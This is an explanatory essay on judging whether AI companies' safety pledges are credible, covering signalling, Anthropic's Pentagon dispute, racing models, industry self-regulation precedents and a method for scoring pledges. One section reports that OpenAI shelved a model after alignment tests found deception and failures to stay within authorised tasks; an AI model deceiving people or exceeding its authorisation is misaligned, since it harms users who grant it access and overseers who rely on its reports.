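A reader can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to judge how much a pledge should count. If 100 of 200 AI companies were careful and the other 100 careless, a reader who knew nothing else would put the chance that any one of them is careful at 50 percent. The percentages below are again illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

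Suppose 95 of 100 careful companies and 90 of 100 careless ones publish a safety pledge. Of the 185 companies with a pledge, 95 are careful. Knowing that a company has made a pledge therefore raises the probability that it is careful only from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

Now suppose 60 of the careful companies and 10 of the careless ones do something expensive, such as giving up a large contract to keep a safeguard. Then 60 of those 70 companies, or 86 percent, are careful.

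Careful companies are about 1.06 times as likely as careless ones to make the pledge but six times as likely to give up the contract, so giving up the contract is much stronger evidence that a company is careful. A more sceptical reader might start with a 20 percent chance that the company is careful, or odds of 1 to 4. If the company gives up the contract, the reader multiplies those odds by six to get 6 to 4, or 60 percent.

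An ulterior motive weakens the evidence because it would lead more careless companies to do the same thing. If 50 of the careless companies would give up the contract for the publicity, the 60 careful ones make up only 55 percent of the companies that give it up. The motive has this effect even if it isn't the company's real one, as long as a careless company would act on it.

The same method applies to companies that publish no pledge. In the first example there are 15 of them, and 5, or 33 percent, are careful. When nearly every company makes a promise, a reader learns much more from a refusal than from another signature. By December 2025 so many companies had a safety framework that a reader could learn little about a company from the fact that it had one. A reader could learn a little more about the Seoul signatories from the fact that they still had none.

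### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The clearest recent test of whether an AI company will accept losses to keep a limit came in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but forbade its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

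In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but refused to drop these two. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or use a wartime production law to force it to comply. Two days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

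A signal's cost is the loss the sender expected when sending it, because a careless company would have weighed the same expected loss. Anthropic knew of the threat before it refused. In evidence the government did not rebut, it later estimated that the full measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence-related customers, and multiple billions of dollars in 2026. Around that time, the journalist Barbara Booth reported that Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $20 billion a year. The company therefore risked a tenth or more of its revenue, far more than the contract was worth.

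Anthropic may have expected to lose less than that. On 5 March, Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation was legally unsound and did not affect the vast majority of them. Anthropic had also made it harder to retreat by vowing in an earlier statement that no punishment would change its position on the two limits. This tied its hands in Fearon's sense, because many people would have noticed if it had then given in.

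The courts have so far protected Anthropic from the worst effects of the government's measures. The California judge, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked them in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's criticism of the government. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair process. But the ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. According to MeriTalk, the department's technology chief said in June that its move to other suppliers was already about two-thirds complete.

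The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that this law does not require a supplier to have hostile intentions. It was enough that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during an operation. The dissenting judge thought that the law did require malice.

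The Pentagon can therefore shut Anthropic out of its contracts, while the California injunction still blocks the wider measures, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree.

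The two courts also disagreed about why the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the Washington majority traced the designation to the failed contract talks and found no link to Anthropic's public statements. On that view, the company was designated because it kept its two limits. Lin thought the government was punishing criticism. If so, Anthropic might have kept the limits with less harm to itself by refusing in private, and part of the harm it suffered is evidence of its willingness to speak out.

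Nearly everyone could see that the refusal was expensive, because Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties on social media and the lawsuit brought months of negotiating emails into the record. Outsiders seldom learn this much about a safety decision.

A Pentagon memo accused Anthropic of using the talks for "public relations", and Hegseth called its stand "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic did stand to gain some publicity. Booth notes that on 28 February Claude overtook ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's American store. The stand may also have helped with recruitment, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a supporting brief in a personal capacity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

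Publicity alone is a weak explanation, however. Free downloads were a poor and uncertain substitute for billions of dollars in sales, and a company that mainly wanted attention had no need to spend three months exchanging draft contract language. A critic can draw a better argument from the order. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two limits and could not see how the military used Claude, so it was risking a great deal for a clause that the military might have broken without Anthropic ever finding out. A company acting on principle might do that, but so might one that cared most about being able to say it had not agreed.

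On balance, Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute is strong evidence that the company will accept losses to keep limits on how customers use its models. It is much weaker evidence about how the company trains and releases them. In the same month, Anthropic published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that withdrew its pledge to pause, so the refusal did not show that the company kept all its commitments.

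### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

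A delay like this costs the company more with each week of lost sales, and outsiders cannot easily estimate the total. Customers could keep paying for OpenAI's older models, and Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* records that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The company seems to have lost weeks rather than a whole generation of products. That could still be a lot of money for a leading developer, but nobody threatened the rest of its business the way the Pentagon threatened Anthropic's.

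People could see that the model was not released, but not how badly it had failed or how close it had been to release. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but noted that OpenAI had not explained publicly what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without the test results, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI made a hard decision to hold back a profitable product or an easy one to hold back a bad one.

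There were also good commercial reasons to wait. Customers give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and will not want one that exceeds its instructions or misreports what it did. Baronchelli compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone debated releasing it. Holding back such a car protects the carmaker as well as its drivers. A second incident like the Hugging Face break-in would also have harmed OpenAI more than the first did.

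The decision is still some evidence that OpenAI is careful. OpenAI wrote its own standard and could have lowered it, or could have let the release slip without giving a reason. Instead it admitted that a nearly finished product had failed a safety test, which is awkward to tell customers and regulators. Suppose 70 percent of careful companies and 40 percent of careless ones would have done the same. A reader who had put the chance that OpenAI is careful at 50 percent would then raise it to 64 percent.

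Evidence about the successor could change the figure further. If GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests its predecessor failed, with the same pass mark, the delay probably improved safety somewhat. But as Barez pointed out, training a model to do better on a particular test may not fix the underlying fault, so the improvement would also have to show up in situations the company had not tested before.

### Why a careful company may send no signal

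A careful company may not send a signal that requires a real sacrifice, so a reader cannot assume that silent companies are careless. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explains why the same problem arises between states. A state that makes a threat wants to look determined. If it really is determined, it loses nothing by giving up the option to back down, since it never expects to use it. A state that wants to reassure a neighbour can disarm to prove that it is peaceful, but disarming exposes it to every other state. Even an honest state would face this risk, so some honest states will not disarm.

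Safety pledges are reassurance, and rivals play the part of everyone else. A developer that holds back a model to show that it is careful loses customers to competitors who may be less careful. Its managers may sincerely believe that this would make the world more dangerous. Such a company could decline to promise a pause, or promise one with an escape clause, for the same reason that a peaceful state keeps its army. (A careless company will of course give the same explanation.)

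An escape clause doesn't necessarily show that a company lacks resolve, because even an honest AI company could lose its place in the market by making a firm promise to stop. Fearon argued that half-hearted threats reveal weakness, since a determined state would tie its hands as tightly as it could. That reasoning applies only when making a firm commitment doesn't harm an honest sender.

Tying hands may also be a poor way to reassure people because the audience does not mind a breach. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking an assurance than for abandoning a threat, or did not punish them at all. Many customers would likewise be pleased if a company broke a promise to wait and released a better model early.

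Governments can also make it harder for companies to signal honestly. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the Washington court to reconsider its ruling for the sake of Anthropic and other developers. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that no company can keep a commitment to safety if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may bring a designation. In Spence's terms, the threat could raise a careful company's cost from 60 to well over 100, and then no company would send the signal. If a developer accepts "all lawful uses" after seeing what happened to Anthropic, that decision reveals much more about its fear of the Pentagon than about its views on autonomous weapons.

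Yoder also warns of the opposite mistake. A rising state has good reason to behave well while others are still strong enough to stop it, whatever it plans to do later. A young AI company that needs regulators' goodwill is in a similar position, so its early restraint is weaker evidence than the same restraint from a company that could safely ignore them.

Suppose a signal is so demanding that only 20 percent of careful companies send it, along with 5 percent of careless ones. If a reader starts out thinking a company is 50 percent likely to be careful, that estimate rises to 80 percent if the company sends the signal and falls only to 46 percent if it stays silent. Silence deserves more weight when an honest company could easily have spoken, for instance by publishing results that it already had from earlier tests and that would not help anyone misuse the model.

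## Forecast whether the promise will hold

A company can make a pledge sincerely and still drop it two years later, when a rival is ahead and the promised safeguard would delay a launch. Forecasting whether it will keep the pledge in that situation means comparing what it would lose by keeping it and by breaking it.

### A simple model

Let K be the cost of keeping the pledge. This is mostly sales lost to delay, minus whatever the company saves by avoiding accidents. Let q be the chance that outsiders discover a breach, F the legal penalty, and R the value of the trust the company would then lose. A company that cares only about money keeps the pledge when

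K < q(F + R).

Suppose a promised round of tests would delay a model long enough to cost the company $300 million, while a discovered breach would cost it $1 billion in lost trust plus a $1 million penalty. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, gives $1 million as the maximum penalty per violation under California's frontier AI law. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering the breach, its expected cost is 0.2 × $1,001 million, or about $200 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so the company skips the tests. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected cost is about $500 million and the company runs them. The break-even chance is 300/1,001, or about 30 percent.

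If a rival releases a better model and the same delay would now cost $800 million, the company keeps its word only if the chance of discovery is at least about 80 percent, even though neither the pledge nor the people who made it have changed. If the cost rises above $1,001 million, the company breaks the pledge even if it is certain to be caught.

In this example, doubling the penalty would lower the break-even chance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The result depends almost entirely on the chance of discovery and the value of trust. These numbers are invented, and an outsider could not estimate the real ones with much confidence, so the model is more useful for showing which changes make a breach more likely.

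R is easy to overestimate. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. If an accident makes people distrust every AI developer, the company that caused it bears only part of the damage, and only that part affects its decision.

### Amending the pledge instead

Instead of secretly breaking a pledge it no longer wants to keep, a company can amend it, which means openly changing or withdrawing it before acting against it. Because the amendment is public, the company is certain to lose some trust, but probably less than if it were caught cheating. The table compares keeping, secretly breaking and amending the pledge, in millions of dollars, with F and R as before.

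| Situation | Keep the pledge | Break it secretly | Amend it openly | Cheapest course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent chance of discovery | 300 | 200 | 250 | Break |
| 50 percent chance of discovery | 300 | 500 | 250 | Amend |
| 50 percent chance, and amending costs more trust | 300 | 500 | 400 | Keep |
| 90 percent chance, but rivals have raised the cost of keeping it | 800 | 901 | 400 | Amend |

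Raising the chance of discovery from 20 to 50 percent stops the secret breach, but the company amends the pledge instead of keeping it. Better monitoring therefore makes companies more honest without necessarily making them more careful. They keep a burdensome pledge only if amending it would also harm them. An open amendment still helps the public, because customers, staff and officials know the safeguard is gone and can respond. The best-known example of an open amendment is Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause.

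### Conditions under which unverified pledges fail

If nobody outside the company checks a pledge, q is low from the start. The pledge is then likely to fail under any of these conditions:

- keeping it becomes more expensive;
- rivals have not made the same promise, so the company loses customers to them by holding back;
- the wording is vague enough for the company to deny that it broke anything;
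- there is no deadline, so there is never a day on which the company has clearly failed;
- the company can amend the pledge whenever it likes;
- new leaders or a new political climate make the promise less valuable to the company.

When a company makes a promise, it often can't know what keeping it will require. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines proposals that would cap the monthly risk of catastrophe from AI and also limit how long development is delayed. Whether a developer can do both depends on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows. If the research makes little progress, staying under the cap could delay development for years.

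The harder a promise is to keep, the more tempted a company also is to avoid finding that a model has crossed a threshold. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for Anthropic's 2026 policy revision, said the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result.

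OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how vague wording can help a company. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent body could settle the matter before release, so OpenAI could release the model first and argue about the wording afterwards.

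A deadline lets anyone see when a company is late, which is impossible with a promise of "continuous improvement". The Seoul signatories had promised their frameworks by February 2025. That month xAI published a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and it did not publish a fuller version until August, six months late.

Anthropic can amend its promises, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026, or a revision about every six months. A company that makes a promise in such a document commits to it only until the next version. Gallagher adds that Anthropic wrote a separate and much less detailed document to comply with California's law, so its more detailed promises stayed voluntary and easy to change.

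The evidence on new leaders is weaker. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the revision, notes that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments he later argued against. People may feel less bound by a promise they did not make. But according to Gallagher, Karnofsky had helped design the original policy, and Amodei ran the company both when it made the promises and when it withdrew them. People changing their minds seems to have mattered more here than new people arriving.

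Politics can change the value of a pledge within months. In his essay on the revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls hoping that the law would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum if political will was strong. If it was weak, he thought, those practices might be the best anyone could get. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without requiring safety frameworks at the federal level. By September, after the summer's break-ins, the same administration was collecting signatures for its accord. A company could therefore expect more trouble for dropping a safeguard in autumn than in spring.

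### Rivals who have not promised

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that wants to drop a promise has an obvious reason to say this, so it helps that economists have examined the argument independently.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model of three labs that each choose how much computing power to use for making their AI more capable. A lab that speeds up improves its own chance of winning the market but bears only a third of the extra risk it creates. With illustrative numbers, racing labs use half their computing power to increase capability, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A rule that slowed all three to the pace that is best for them as a group would cut that chance to 6 percent.

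If only one lab slows to that pace, its rivals slow from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. One lab slowing alone achieves about 27 percent of what the common rule would. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again. The 75 percent is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not a measurement. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead, the common rule prevents less harm, but the labs still race.

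In Gan's model, each lab chooses one pace and sticks to it, so it cannot retaliate when a rival speeds up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch and respond to each other while safety research advances at a steady rate. Both firms race if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, and the leader will sometimes pause until safety research or its rival catches up, purely to protect its own profits. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. A pledge could be most useful then, because it might convince each firm that the other will hold back.

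Mutual restraint requires firms to see what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. AI companies keep their strongest models in-house for a time. Secrecy therefore makes pledges harder for the public to check and firms less willing to keep them.

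An experiment with people gives some support to these worries. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more immediately but increased the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had, and those who had fallen behind chose it more often than those ahead.

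The planned part of the experiment found no significant effects, either from raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 percent or from participants' general attitude to risk. The results about opponents and falling behind come from later, exploratory analysis, and the participants were not running companies. Those results suggest that a company is most likely to break its promise just after a rival has broken a similar one.

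### Promises backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models what happens if developers can punish each other for breaking a promise. In the model, a developer that skips safety precautions moves faster but may cause a disaster in which it loses everything.

Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60 percent chance of disaster, and the prize is worth 100 per unit of time at normal speed. (This leaves out the small income that developers earn along the way.) Two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each. Two careless ones also share it but keep their winnings only 40 percent of the time, so they get 1.5 × 50 × 0.4, or 30 each. If only one is careless, that developer takes the whole prize and gets 1.5 × 100 × 0.4, or 60, while the careful one gets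 almost nothing. Each developer therefore does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither did.

Han and colleagues then let the two developers promise each other to be careful. The promise takes effect only if both make it. The other developer or an outside institution can then slow down whoever breaks it. In simulations where developers copy successful strategies, the strategy of promising, keeping the promise and punishing cheats prevails in much of the range where this dilemma arises. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers who promise and then cheat also survive. Unsafe behaviour is also more common when an institution's punishment is weaker.

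Developers in the model may also decline to promise, and nobody punishes them for it. Unlike punishing all risk-taking, this leaves developers free to take the faster approach when the danger is low, which is better for everyone.

The result depends on two optimistic assumptions. The first is that developers can always see when a partner has cheated, so q is effectively 1. The second is that a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, whereas a real one could harm people who never joined the race. The model therefore supports voluntary promises when breaches are visible and hurt the developer responsible, but most AI safety pledges have so far met neither condition.

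### The chemical industry's record

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety programme, is an example of an industry making promises without sanctions. A board member of the industry's trade association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme set out more than 100 management practices but no emissions levels. A member had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but decided for itself how much to reduce. Members graded their own progress each year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association had never expelled a member for falling short.

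King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, worked. American factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each factory with others of its size and type.

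Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join. Some may have joined for cover, or because they had the most to learn. Members improved no faster than non-members. In one analysis, members appeared to improve more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for lasting differences between firms. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that membership did not help than that it slowed improvement.

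One reason for caution is that emissions across the industry fell by nearly half during the period. Non-members also improved faster after the programme began, possibly because it drew attention to them. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in ways that emissions data don't capture, such as preparing for accidents.

The nuclear power industry did better. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, could take its findings to the federal regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox think the threat of enforcement explains much of the difference, but they note that the industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition between them.

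By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

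### What happened to climate targets

Corporate climate targets provide a larger sample of individual promises. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms whose outcome the media reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the target | 633 | 61 percent | 48 |
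| Missed the target | 88 | 8 percent | 3 |
| Stopped reporting on the target | 320 | 31 percent | 0 |

Finnair, for example, did not mention its 2020 climate target in its financial statements when that year arrived, and it had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Some firms that stopped reporting on their target had replaced it with a more ambitious one, so silence did not always mean failure. But among the silent firms whose results Jiang and colleagues could work out from published emissions, 63 percent had missed their target. If that rate held for all 320 silent firms, about 290 firms in the full sample, or 28 percent, missed their target, and more than two-thirds of those never reported it.

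The study found that missing a target had no significant effect on a firm's share price, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet firms had gained better media sentiment and ratings when they announced the targets. Only three failures reached the news, and in each case the firm had admitted the failure in its own reports.

If q were as low as 3 in 88, a pledge that cost $300 million to keep would hold only if exposure cost the company about $8.8 billion. Some other results fit the model. Firms met fewer targets in materials and energy, where cutting emissions is hard, and more where the media paid closer attention to emissions. More targets disappeared in countries that required environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may have found it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, much as the company in the earlier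 example amended its pledge when discovery became more likely.

Companies continue to set climate targets. *Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed one in 2025, and warns that many of these targets are at risk.

### What carries over to AI

AI safety pledges have much in common with these promises. Companies write the terms, largely judge their own compliance, get attention for the announcement and seldom face serious consequences if they fall short. Responsible Care is a particularly close parallel because it also prescribed processes and let each company choose what results to aim for. In both industries, companies that break a pledge are more likely to stay silent than to admit it, and membership of a programme is not evidence of better behaviour.

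The percentages for climate targets do not apply directly to AI pledges. A climate target has a number and a date, and a firm has years to work towards it. Many AI pledges apply only if a model reaches some threshold, which may happen suddenly and when stopping would hurt the company most. The 61 percent success rate is therefore probably too optimistic for AI pledges that demand a large sacrifice, though it may be too pessimistic for easier ones, such as publishing a report with each model.

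Broken promises also come to light differently in AI. Reporters watch a few AI companies far more closely than anyone watched a thousand climate targets, and an accident can expose a missing safeguard, though only after the harm is done. But King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made factories publish their emissions, and nobody could do the same for AI companies' unreleased models. Like nuclear power, AI has few important companies, but they compete much harder than the nuclear operators did.

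### Conviction and culture

The main objection to the model is that people also keep promises because they think they should. A company's leaders may care about keeping their word, and a pledge can change what employees regard as normal. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop describe Responsible Care as an attempt to change the culture of chemical companies. King and Lenox thought shared values, embarrassment in front of other executives and the exchange of good methods might work without formal penalties, but found no sign in the emissions data that they had.

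The climate study supports the objection more. Most firms met their targets even though missing them seems to have had almost no consequences. For some firms, the cuts must have been cheap or even profitable, because saving energy saves money. But the firms that missed their targets had not set more ambitious ones than the others, so easy targets probably don't fully explain the result.

The model can include conviction as C, the amount a company's leaders would give up simply to keep their word. They keep the pledge when K − C < q(F + R). In the first example, keeping the pledge cost $300 million and breaking it cost about $200 million. Leaders who would sacrifice $150 million for their word would keep it, but they would break it if rivals raised the cost of keeping it to $800 million. Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon suggests that on some subjects its leaders will risk billions.

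Investors may limit how far a company can act on its convictions. Gallagher cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that the people who pay for billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company founded for safety must behave much like any other to stay at the frontier.

Sincere concern about safety can also lead a company to break a promise. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let less responsible rivals take the lead. An executive who believes this may drop a pledge to pause with a clear conscience. When leaders say they care about safety, it helps to ask whether they think safety depends more on keeping this promise or on keeping up with rivals.

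## Turn the wording into questions and check the public record

People often argue about whether a company broke its word without looking up what it promised. A reader with a few hours and an internet connection can do better by turning the promise into indicators, yes-or-no questions that evidence can settle. The procedure has six steps:

1. Save the exact text, with its date and web address, and put a copy in a public web archive.
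2. Mark who has to do what, by when, what triggers the duty, who judges whether the company has met it, and which escape clauses apply.
3. Split the promise into indicators, keeping as close to its wording as possible.
4. Write down what evidence would settle each indicator before looking for any.
5. Search the company's own documents first and outside sources second, and keep a list of where you looked.
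6. Record each answer as "done", "not done" or "no evidence found", with the source and the date.

Readers who skip the fourth step tend to find what they expected, judging every document inadequate if they distrust the company or accepting a press release if they like it. The sixth step matters because "not done" is an accusation that needs evidence, such as a deadline that passed with nothing published, while "no evidence found" means only that the search turned up nothing.

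### One pledge, step by step

The Seoul promise of May 2024 is good to practise on because it has a deadline. xAI, one of the signatories, can serve as the example.

Saving the text also preserves the list of signatories, which can change. AGORA's copy, collected in September 2024, lists sixteen organisations. The British government added more names to the official page on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. Someone who saw only the later page might assume that all the companies had nine months to prepare.

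The text contains several promises, and marking up two of them shows how different they are.

| | Publish a framework | Hold back a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | Not develop or deploy the model at all |
| By when | The next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 | No date |
| Trigger | None | No safeguard can keep the risk below the company's thresholds |
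| Who judges | Nobody named | The company |
| Escape clause | The company may withhold some sensitive details | The company may change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons |

The clause about changing approaches covers the eight numbered paragraphs of the commitments. The deadline is outside those paragraphs, so on a plain reading the clause does not excuse a late framework.

The next question is what counts as a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the published documents, named six organisations in December 2025 that had signed but published nothing. It separately listed IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight of twenty signatories as having failed. The two counts differ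 only in how they treat IBM and Samsung, so a reader should settle such questions in advance. For xAI, the important rule is that a draft does not count here.

Three groups have done much of the searching. METR recorded what each framework contained. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared xAI's draft framework with the finished version. For its *AI Safety Index* report card (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, looked for signs that anyone at xAI was carrying out the framework.

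| Indicator | What would settle it | Finding | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did xAI publish a safety framework by 10 February 2025? | A finished document | A draft in February, a finished version in August | Not done by the deadline, done later |
| Does the framework contain thresholds that would stop a release? | A threshold and a stated consequence | Careful readers disagree | Disputed |
| Does it contain a condition for halting development? | Any stated condition | None as of December 2025 | Not done |
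| Does it explain how outsiders are involved? | Any explanation, since the pledge asks how they are involved "if at all" | xAI may show vetted testers unredacted documents | Done |
| Has xAI assigned enough resources to carry it out? | A named team, with its size or budget | No public sign of a meaningful safety team | No evidence found |

Reviewers disagree about the thresholds in xAI's framework. METR credits it with thresholds and a condition for halting deployment. But Stelling and colleagues note that the final version lacks specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. All three can be right, because a framework can contain numbers and conditions without obliging the company to act on them. Splitting the indicator again would separate three questions: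 whether there is a number, whether it measures a dangerous capability, and what xAI must do when a model reaches it.

The missing condition for halting development counts as "not done" because xAI promised to put such a process in a public document, which anyone can read. The resources can't be judged the same way, because xAI could have a large safety team that it never mentions, and it did not answer the institute's survey.

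Combining all this into one verdict loses most of the information. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025) announced that most of the sixteen companies, "including Mistral AI, Meta, and xAI", had failed to live up to every component of the promise. But Meta had published a framework, xAI had a draft, and Mistral had neither.

### Sixteen companies and thirty questions

Wang and colleagues applied this method to the White House commitments of 2023, and their study is still a good model for similar checks. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. For example, they turned the phrase "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children", from the commitment on societal risks, into four indicators. Checking 16 companies against all 30 indicators required 480 judgements.

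A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. Some indicators needed a further rule. For example, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify the team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They collected each company's main documents, used an AI search engine to run a scripted search for each company on each indicator, and checked the results by hand. Each company therefore controlled its own score, which is fair to the companies but also rewards those that publish a lot about themselves.

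Two researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76 percent. They discussed the rest with their co-authors. If two trained people disagree this often on yes-or-no questions, a reader working alone will get some wrong too, so it helps to have a sceptical friend score the same pledge separately.

The average score was 52 or 53 percent, depending on the version of the paper. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better.

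| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with government |
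| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed risks |
| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The score for model weights is 17 percent in the abstract but 22.9 percent in the results section. The figures differ because of Palantir, which the text lists among the companies that scored nothing but the table of scores gives full marks. With either figure, it is the lowest of the eight scores, but the inconsistency is a reason to check the individual entry before repeating a company's score. Wang and colleagues published all 480 entries with their reasons.

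### What a zero means

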